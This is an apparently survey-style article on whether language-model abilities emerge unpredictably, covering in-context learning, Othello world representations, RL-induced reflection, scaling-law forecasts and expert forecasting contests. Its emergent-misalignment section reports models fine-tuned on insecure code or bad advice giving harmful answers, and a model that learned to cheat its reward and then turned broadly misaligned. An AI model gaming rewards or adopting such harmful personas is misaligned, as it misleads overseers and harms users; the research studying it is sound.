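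Tests of one token also leave open how a whole benchmark score would change. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model passed different prompts for the same skill at different times in training, and they used single prompts partly for that reason. A benchmark averages over thousands of questions, so its score could climb gradually even if the model abruptly learned to answer each one. That would fit Du and colleagues' finding that MMLU scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. A sudden jump in a whole benchmark would then need a further cause, such as a skill that nearly all the questions share, perhaps answering in the right format.

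Several complete runs at a size where scores start to rise would be a better test than restarts, and a large company could do them. Training the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model twenty times with different seeds would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third more than training the largest GPT-3 once.

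## Reports of behaviour that training did not aim at

Behaviour that designers did not aim at can develop without a sudden gain in performance. The training objective is usually on record, so a report can show that the designers did not specify the behaviour. It is much harder to show that the behaviour was absent from the training data or that nobody could have foreseen it.

### In-context learning

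GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained only to predict the next token, yet GPT-3 could often perform a new task after a few examples in its prompt. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, illustrate this kind of in-context learning with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 answers 12, which fits the pattern because every sum in the prompt is one too high. In another test, researchers told models that "winking at pringles" means indulging in frivolity. The models then correctly interpreted new sentences containing the phrase, which they could hardly have memorised because the researchers had made it up.

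GPT-3's developers hoped the model would learn from examples in its prompt, although the training objective did not specify this ability. They set out to test how well it did so in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In-context learning in GPT-3 is therefore emergent relative to the objective, but not relative to the developers' hopes.

The training data also gave some reason to expect this ability. Text is full of lists, tables and sets of exercises in which later entries follow the pattern of earlier ones, so a model that continues patterns will predict the next token better. The ability also still depends on the data. Bonial and colleagues cite evidence that even the copying of repeated random tokens, which induction heads perform, works less well when those tokens were rare in pretraining.

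However, a low loss does not guarantee in-context learning. The training objective does not require the ability, so training may not preserve it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on languages such as Basque. One version received only the new language, while another also received 20 per cent English. Both ended up predicting the new language almost equally well, but the version trained without English lost nearly all its in-context learning within 2,000 steps, while the other kept more than 94 per cent of it. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning can also appear in small transformers during training and later disappear as the network comes to rely on a different method.

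### Do other abilities reduce to in-context learning?

Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that many reported emergent abilities are a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language, which would mean that a long list of surprising abilities could be counted as one.

Lu and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between base models, which have only had pretraining, and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model can answer a question without seeing examples, so it can seem to have a separate ability for each kind of question. Lu and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning merely lets a model use in-context learning without explicit examples.

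Lu and colleagues ran about 1,000 experiments, which Bonial and colleagues outline. Without examples, base models could not solve the benchmark tasks, such as working out from clues which of five books is leftmost on a shelf. With examples in the prompt, they could solve some of the tasks, and these overlapped substantially with the tasks that instruction-tuned models solved without examples. Lu and colleagues concluded that base models' success with examples and instruction-tuned models' success without them probably share a mechanism. On their account, in-context learning improves as models grow, until it is strong enough for a particular task.

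The overlap is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because some tasks are easier than others. If two models each solved the ten easiest of twenty tasks, the overlap would be complete even if they worked in different ways. A later study found that the scores of base and instruction-tuned models are correlated after accounting for the tasks used in instruction tuning, but differences in task difficulty could produce that correlation too.

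In-context learning may also be less simple than the argument requires. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Yang and colleagues traced how several models complete abstract patterns such as ABA. Early attention heads convert tokens into abstract variables, later ones predict the next variable, and others convert that variable back into a token. The heads that predict the next variable are largely different from ordinary induction heads. Four versions of GPT-2 lacked robust heads for the first step and did poorly on the task. If in-context learning includes mechanisms like these, explaining an ability as in-context learning doesn't show that the ability is shallow.

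The reduction to in-context learning also leaves much of the original surprise, because nobody specified that ability either, and developers can't predict which tasks a model will manage at which size just from knowing that it has it. Lu and colleagues' experiments also predate models trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning. Bonial and colleagues apply their similar account to such models, but exclude systems that use tools or act as agents.

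Some of their evidence that language models can't reason is also out of date. In a 2023 study, the best model scored 0.4 on a test of recognising social blunders, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. That model was a version of Flan-T5, which is very weak by current standards.

### A board inside a network trained on lists of moves

A model trained on the board game Othello is a clearer case, because its developers controlled all of its training data. Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. Placing a disc flips any line of opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs, and every move must flip at least one disc.

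Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. Each token began as a list of random numbers, so nothing in the input showed that C4 is below B4, that there was a board, or that discs had colours. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) emphasises that this differs from training a system to win, because the moves followed no strategy.

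After training, the model's first choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had not seen was only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to detect the state of the board from the network's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from these activations, in this case whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares when they used the network's seventh layer. The same kind of probe misclassified 26 per cent of squares when it used an untrained network, so training had added most of the information.

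A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the internal board would change the model's moves:

1. Give the model the start of a game and use the probe to read the board.
2. Choose one square, such as a white disc on E6, and adjust the activations until the probe reads that square as black.
3. Make the same change in each later layer, since those layers also draw on unaltered information from earlier moves.
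4. Compare the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a legal game. The original predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board, and the intervention reduced this to 0.12. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second set is the better test because its positions could not have appeared in the training data.

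Some researchers had reason to be surprised by this result, because they had argued that predicting sequences would teach a model only surface correlations. But Li and colleagues designed the experiment to look for a board, and an earlier study had suggested that a model trained on chess moves tracks the position, so they had reason to expect it. The task was another reason to expect it, since which moves are legal depends on which discs are where, and a network that predicts legal moves in new games therefore has to compute something about the board. It was less obvious that researchers would be able to read and edit the network's representation of the board.

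Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report recovering the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy and find that the models learned similar features. A researcher who knew these results would expect the next model to learn a board too.

Millière and Buckner, however, describe later research suggesting that the original model uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, instead of one consistent method. An invented example is "if the last move was D3, D4 was white and D5 was black, then D4 is now black". Together, many such rules could give the right board nearly all the time.

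This does not undermine the intervention test, because changing the internal board still changed the model's moves in the right way. But it makes the board less like the compact internal description that Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that the model uses its board to play out future moves.

### Reflection under reinforcement learning

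In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero had learned to reconsider its own working. DeepSeek trained a base model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the response had the required format. During training, the responses became longer, and the model began to go back over earlier steps in them.

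The developers wanted a model that reasoned better, so they intended its scores to rise, but they did not specify reflection in the reward. Similarly, the network that learned modular addition was trained to give correct answers, and its training did not specify the trigonometric method it used.

Other researchers have asked whether this kind of training adds new abilities or only makes a model use existing ones more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using a measure called pass@k. The researchers let a model attempt each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of solving the problem is

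1 − (1 − q)^k.

The trained models did better when k was small, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models consistently caught up and overtook them on mathematical benchmarks. Suppose, for example, a base model has a 10 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems out of 100, and no chance of solving the rest. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 per cent chance per attempt on 60 of the problems but no chance on the other 40.

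| Attempts per problem | Problems solved by the base model | Problems solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 54 |
| 10 | 52 | 60 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 |

Training has made the model much more reliable on most of the problems, but it no longer solves some others that it used to solve occasionally. Whether it has gained a capability depends on the definition. If a capability is something that a model can do reliably, the trained model has gained the ability to solve 60 problems. If one success in a hundred attempts is enough, it has gained no new abilities and has lost the ability to solve 20 problems.

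*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. This matters most when there are many attempts. A faulty method that gives the right answer 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a hundred attempts. The researchers counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning improved the models for every number of attempts. The improvement began early in training and generalised smoothly, so it didn't depend on a late jump. This is a good reply to the comparison of final answers, though the result now depends on how accurately someone can judge the reasoning.

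The starting model affects whether such behaviour appears. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes experiments by Ye and colleagues, who trained several base models on mathematics and programming. When they rewarded only correct answers, behaviour such as backtracking and checking appeared in only one combination of model and subject. When they also rewarded longer responses with explicit intermediate steps, it appeared across several model families. These results make the behaviour less surprising, because some base models may already be close to showing it, and because the extra reward favours something similar, since checking one's work makes a response longer.

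*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites more recent evidence that reinforcement learning may improve performance less by adding knowledge than by activating or rearranging abilities the base model already has. A recent study of eight models by Wang and colleagues leaves more room for new abilities. They found that reinforcement learning tended first to make low-level steps such as arithmetic more reliable, and then to change how the model planned. They interpret a model's apparent moments of sudden insight as the discovery of a new strategy. Both accounts could be right if the new strategies combine steps the base model could already perform.

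It is also unclear how much the written reflection contributes to the answer. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking whether the answer changes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a measure of this kind and concludes that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning. Millière and Buckner report evidence that whether a model's written reasoning is logically valid can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its answer is correct. A passage that begins "wait, let me check" may therefore be an imitation of checking. A base model's training data could easily contain such passages, because people often write down their second thoughts when solving problems online.

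### Emergent misalignment

The developers of R1-Zero wanted better reasoning, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a behaviour that nobody had been trying to produce. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller dataset) on examples in which an assistant responds to programming requests with insecure code. The training objective was only to reproduce those responses. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

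*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, and about 50 per cent of those from the later GPT-4.1. The main test had only eight questions, so the rates depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

In a control experiment, the user requested similar insecure code for a computer security class. Models fine-tuned on those examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The survey also distinguishes the effect from jailbreaking, which gets a model to comply with harmful requests. A model with emergent misalignment can give a harmful answer to a harmless question.

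There is unusually good evidence that people did not expect this result. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, one of the researchers says the team was very lucky, because the discovery required several separate steps, any of which could easily not have happened. Turner and colleagues, who later studied the effect in smaller models, say that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. Hindsight can't distort such a survey, though the experts might have predicted the result better with access to measurements of the model.

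Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and at higher rates than with insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on these three kinds of advice gave misaligned answers 27, 35 and 27 per cent of the time on 168 prompts from other subjects.

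### Why narrow training might spread

One explanation is that the model had already grouped insecure code with other harmful things during pretraining. Quanta Magazine gives this explanation when describing the views of Sara Hooker, who led the research institute Cohere Labs. Fine-tuning on insecure code would then make the rest of the group more likely too, including praise of Nazis and misogyny. A related explanation is that fine-tuning gives the model a malicious persona. People who secretly write dangerous code for others may well be malicious in other ways, and text by or about them would reflect that.

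Some measurements of the models' internal activity support these explanations. Soligo and colleagues found an activation pattern, or direction, that accompanies misaligned answers. Removing it from models fine-tuned on other datasets reduced their misalignment by 78 to 90 per cent, according to the survey. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they call a toxic persona, that they could adjust to increase or reduce misalignment.

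In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation and argue that the effect is a predictable form of generalisation from the training data. They collected 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully, and recorded the activations each one produced before fine-tuning. They then measured how far each prompt was from the average of the prompts in the harmful training set.

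After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training set. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean the closest prompts always received the most harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

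The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works. It was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which are less noisy than individual answers. It also comes from whichever layer of the network gave the best result. For three of the four training sets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may leave more room for a harmful answer. This was not true of the insecure code set, so open-endedness can't fully explain the correlation.

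Li, Dai and colleagues also tested the effect of format by rewriting advice examples as code and code examples as advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. This fits their account, because the test questions resemble requests for advice more than requests for code. It may also explain why the medical, financial and sports datasets had stronger effects than insecure code.

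Their results are also evidence against a single direction for all misalignment. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. When the researchers tried to correct the medical model by removing the insecure-code direction, the model became more misaligned.

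These findings help explain emergent misalignment, but they do not fully settle whether developers could have predicted it. Developers can use distance to rank prompts by how harmful the answers will probably be, but not to predict whether fine-tuning on insecure code will produce harmful answers at all, which was the unexpected finding. The researchers also knew about the effect when they decided what to measure. Someone who had the same activations in 2024 would have had little reason to compare programming requests with questions about ordinary life.

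*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says it is still an open question why such narrow training generalises so broadly. It also warns that testing only the fine-tuned model can confuse the effects of fine-tuning with harmful behaviour the model already had. Its benchmark therefore measures the change from the original model across eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and compares each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one.

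The effect can occur without deliberately harmful examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues found it in a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, obtaining the reward without properly doing the task. According to the survey, misalignment stayed flat for about 50 training steps and then rose sharply. Earlier experiments had already given researchers a reason to look for the effect, and the security-class control had suggested a remedy. When the researchers told the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable, misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still learned to take them.

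## Tests of what researchers and methods predicted

Researchers can measure surprise by comparing a recorded forecast with the outcome. The forecast might be of a large model's loss, its score on one task, or the best score anyone will report by a certain date. Forecasts of loss have been much more accurate than forecasts of scores on single tasks. The accuracy of forecasts tied to a date also depends on what companies choose to build and when they announce it.

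Many published tests are hindcasts, in which researchers fit a curve to small models and compare it with results they already have for a larger one. This can be a fair test of a method, but the researchers may have chosen a formula that happens to fit those results. A forecast registered in advance is therefore stronger evidence.

### Forecasts of the loss

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, call it paradoxical that developers can predict a large model's loss but not its specific capabilities. They cite power laws for loss that fit dozens of data points over several orders of magnitude, and three steep curves for capabilities. Two are the familiar curves for arithmetic and MMLU. The third is for Google models that write short programs. The share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent as the models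 grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude.

Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. The comparison explains how the two patterns can coexist, but it doesn't show that single tasks are unpredictable. The water level in a harbour varies far more than the average sea level, yet tide tables predict it years ahead. They examined completed curves and did not score anyone's forecast of the next point.

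OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that engineers did make in advance. They fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and b is negative. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and tested it on the company's own computer code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI says the forecast was highly accurate, and the plotted point lies close to the curve. But the report gives no numerical error, and it withholds GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

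The choice of formula matters even for much shorter extrapolations. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tests several formulas on seven large runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the 400 runs used for fitting. Its own formula did about as well as one designed for that dataset and substantially better than the Chinchilla formula.

Predictable loss also depends on careful engineering. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) at each size, they could not find a reliable scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it became accurate.

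This is because small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A forecaster who tunes the small models badly will therefore see noise instead of a regular curve. OpenAI likewise says that a large part of the GPT-4 project was building methods that behave predictably at different scales.

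### The forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a test that asks for short functions in the programming language Python. The engineers used models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered the forecast before training ended. They did not extrapolate the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that are correct. Instead they took its logarithm for each problem, averaged over problems, and fitted

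−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where α and k are positive constants.

An invented example shows how the same data can support different expectations. Suppose that all the problems are equally hard and that three small models, each with ten times the compute of the last, have pass rates of 1.8, 6.9 and 17 per cent. The left side of the formula is then about 4.0, 2.7 and 1.8, so it shrinks by a third at each step. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would be 0.53 after three more tenfold increases, which corresponds to a pass rate of 59 per cent. A straight line through the last two pass rates would give 47 per cent.

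*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a curve of this kind from the scaling law for loss. If the loss on every token of the right answer falls towards zero as a power of model size N, with the same exponent α, then the probability of the whole answer is approximately

exp(−cN^(−α)).

The method forecasts jumps in exact-match scores using the same reasoning that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to explain them. It samples answers until one is correct, so it can measure pass rates too small for an ordinary test to detect.

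The GPT-4 forecast was impressive on problems that small models could already solve occasionally. OpenAI did not test the method where those models seemed to have no ability at all, which is the case that matters most in the dispute over jumps. It left out the 15 hardest problems because it could not reliably estimate small models' very low pass rates on them. It divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and plotted the results for the third easiest. It says the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

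OpenAI also acknowledges that some capabilities remain hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out, earlier models did worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Scores that are still at chance

If every small model scores at chance, their scores are almost no help in predicting when a larger model will improve. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to make that prediction by fine-tuning small models on the task itself. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, meaning when they are weaker, than models that haven't been fine-tuned. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models beat chance.

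Their method has four steps:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model that is still at chance when it sees only a few examples in its prompt.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of data from the task.
3. Estimate how the loss at which scores leave chance depends on the amount of data.
4. Extend that relationship back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

They represent the score by a flat line followed by a straight rise:

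score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which improvement starts, B is the score before that point, and A is the slope after it. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, by the formula

E(D) = k · (ln D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants that they fit to the results.

They fitted these formulas to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. The tests were MMLU, the mathematical word problems of GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and CoLA, which tests the ability to judge whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the observed one, measured in loss. When they held back the more heavily trained checkpoints, the method still worked at 4.3 times the compute of the remaining checkpoints on MMLU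 and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

In another experiment, Snell and colleagues estimated that LLaMA 2 would start to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming test, at a loss 0.15 below that of its 70-billion-parameter version. They calculated that reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters, 4.6 times as many. An error of 0.1 in loss in that range could therefore make the predicted size wrong by a factor of two or more.

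In the four successful tests, Snell and colleagues predicted results that were already known, and they compared different formulas on those same four tests. One of their forecasts for GSM8K failed even though another, made from weaker models, succeeded, and they attribute this to noise. They could not check their APPS forecast because it was for a model that did not exist. They predicted where improvement would start, not how high the score would go.

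Even so, the method weakens the claim that small models show no sign of a coming jump, because fine-tuning can reveal information that their scores don't.

### Multiple-choice tests and irregular curves

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why multiple-choice scores can be hard to forecast even when the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. The score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and each of three others 0.2 answers correctly, but if it gives the right option 0.4 and one wrong option 0.5, it answers incorrectly.

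A larger model can therefore assign more probability to the right answer than a smaller one does and still be scored as wrong. Suppose that a small model assigns a probability of 0.05 to the right option and 0.04 to its closest rival, with the rest spread over other options and words that are not options. A larger model assigns 0.30 to the right option and 0.35 to the rival. The right option is six times as probable in the larger model, but only the small model is scored as correct, because the larger one ranks the rival first.

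Researchers tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute. For about 90 per cent of questions in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. When they compared the right answer only with the other options listed, that share fell to about 40 per cent. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Scoring with the Brier score did not restore it, although earlier researchers had used that score to smooth out apparent jumps.

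This account of where information gets lost is convincing, but its evidence is correlation rather than forecast error. Individual questions can be erratic while their average is steady. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues reply that shifts between wrong options need not cancel out, because a shift's effect depends on how close each option is to the right one. They suggest forecasting the wrong options separately for each question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

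*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often scores follow a simple curve. On 18 tasks (39 per cent), performance improved smoothly enough to fit the standard formula relating it to pretraining loss. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Only a sudden rise resembles a scale jump, so not all 28 irregular tasks are examples of emergence.

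They also found that small changes in the experiment could alter the curve. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved regularly in another, which used a different number of answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better.

Lourie, Hu and Cho arrived at the figure of 39 per cent by sorting curves by their shape, and did not score predictions for larger models. The figure is therefore not a success rate for forecasts, although Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite the work as showing that only a minority of such laws extrapolate reliably. A better formula may predict some of the irregular curves, and some smooth ones may bend just beyond the data.

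### Forecasts during a training run

Patel and colleagues tried to forecast one model's performance at the end of training. They gave each checkpoint a written solution to a problem and measured how well it predicted the solution's tokens, for example by how often the next token was among its top five predictions. A model may predict a solution's tokens quite well before it can produce a solution itself. The researchers calculated 80 such measures and, for each benchmark, selected the one that extrapolated best within the early part of training.

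A new method used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to forecast its scores after 1.4 million steps. Across ten benchmarks, the method's average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from the amount of training. It was the most accurate on only five of the ten, and its largest error was 6.9 points. The final scores already existed when the forecasts were made, and the experiment covered only one training run, so it doesn't show that the method works across model sizes.

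Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted the timing of an abrupt improvement rather than a final score. Timing is hard to predict because, as Baherwani and colleagues found, the same skill can appear at very different points in runs that differ only in their random seed. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language. The models learned to continue repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the attention head that records the previous token had formed.

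Howe turned this into a rule that the skill will appear 825 to 1,125 steps after a measure of that head passes 0.10. Howe fixed the rule before two further tests. It was right in all ten runs of a wider network and in nine of ten runs with a new artificial language. A rule based on the training loss put the original 30 runs in order equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps' warning.

Howe then looked for cases where the rule would fail. In a language where the previous token was useful for another reason, the rule gave false alarms in all ten runs that could not learn the skill. Adding a second condition to the rule removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the warning and the skill, so a fixed number of steps no longer predicted when the skill would appear. Across 80 runs, the warning came about 84 per cent of the way to the improvement,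 and a rule based on this proportion passed another test on five new runs.

This is good evidence that an abrupt change need not surprise someone who can look inside the network. However, it comes from one researcher's preprint on two-layer models, and the method relies on already knowing which internal part comes first. The forecaster must also do most of the training before the warning appears, so the method does not derive the ability without running the system.

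The table compares the tests for which the distance of the forecast is clear.

| Source | What it predicts | How far ahead | Reported error | Made in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's loss | At least 10,000 times the compute | No figure; "high accuracy" | Yes |
| OpenAI | Pass rate on most HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 times the compute | No figure; too high on the easiest group | Yes |
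| Snell and colleagues | Loss at which four scores leave chance | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Within 0.1 | No |
| Patel and colleagues | Ten benchmark scores in one run | About 18 times the training steps | 2.4 points on average | No |
| Howe | When a skill appears in one run | About 975 steps | Within 150 steps of the central forecast in 19 of 20 runs | Yes |

The forecasts that extrapolate furthest in scale are of loss, or of tasks on which small models already have some success. When the small models score at chance, forecasts extend to only a few times their scale. If a lack of useful measurements were the main difficulty, it would produce this pattern, but the tests differ too much to isolate that cause.

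### Forecasts by people

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best published score was about 7 per cent. The forecasters' central estimate for the end of June 2022 was about 13 per cent. By then, Google's model Minerva had scored 50 per cent. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, where they predicted 57 per cent and the result was about 67, but they slightly overestimated progress on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

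The size of the error on MATH depended heavily on the deadline. Google published the Minerva result on the day the forecasts fell due, and Steinhardt remarked on how much difference one day had made. If Google had waited a week, the same forecast would have looked far better, with no change in Minerva's abilities. The contest therefore tested how well forecasters could predict what would be public by a given date, not just what a network could learn.

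More recent panels have also tended to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records, says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Such panels are valuable because they record who expected what. But a low median can hide forecasters who were right, and one new training method can raise scores on several benchmarks at once, in which case underestimating ten of them is weaker evidence than ten independent mistakes would be.

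Simple statistical methods can also use the dates of past results. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares ways to predict benchmark results for the next month or year. Compared with averaging all earlier results, assuming that the latest result would persist reduced the average error by about a fifth for monthly forecasts and a third for yearly ones. Every method that fitted a monthly trend did better still. The average of all earlier results is a weak baseline when scores are rising, but the comparison shows that even a crude forecast should account for when each model came out.

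### Why progress over time is not a scale jump

Scores on a single benchmark can rise quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by only about 14 to 15 points a year, or roughly 7 points in six months. The index rose by about 41 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra.

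The units differ, so the two rates can't be compared directly. But a fast rise on one test is compatible with steady progress underneath. One common way to model this uses the log-odds of a score p:

ln(p / (1 − p)).

The log-odds were about −5.3 in March and 0.5 in September. If they had risen at a constant rate, the score would have been roughly 30 per cent in late July. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July. One intermediate result can't establish the curve, and the close match may be luck. Still, if most puzzles in a test are about equally hard, the test can go from nearly impossible to mostly solved while general ability improves steadily.

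Neither rate shows the effect of model size alone, because successive models also differ in their training data, in how developers train them after pretraining and in how much computation they use for each answer. Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, and on the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

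Minerva is an even clearer example. Its largest version was built from PaLM and had the same 540 billion parameters. PaLM scored about 9 per cent on MATH. Further training on mathematical and scientific text raised this to about 34 per cent, and taking the most common of many answers raised it to 50 per cent. A plot of the best score against time would show a leap, even though all three scores came from models of the same size.

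*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds a similar effect across thousands of models. It estimates the score that a strong model can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, and tests estimates based on earlier generations of models against later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models that scored within the estimated limit differed from the expected share by less than 2 percentage points. In mathematics, however, the limit for the same pretraining compute kept rising. A forecaster who knew the compute but not the new training methods would have predicted scores that were too low.

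### Whose expectations failed

The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest relied on the scores and research that were public in 2021, and they were wrong about MATH. They did not know what Google would train, on what data, or when it would announce the result. GPT-3's developers knew much more about their system, but they were wrong to doubt that a larger model of the same kind could pass Word in Context. OpenAI's engineers had measurements from smaller versions of GPT-4 and were mostly right about its loss and coding score. It would therefore be misleading to say that researchers in general did or did not expect what large models could do.

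A large error can also be due to chance. Well-calibrated 90 per cent intervals should miss the result one time in ten, so across ten independent questions there is a 65 per cent chance of at least one miss. A search through a long list of benchmarks will therefore find some surprises, even if the forecasters are excellent.

A forecast can also be wrong without a new capability emerging. GPT-4 did worse than its developers had forecast on the easiest coding problems, and the image models in Steinhardt's contest fell short of expectations.

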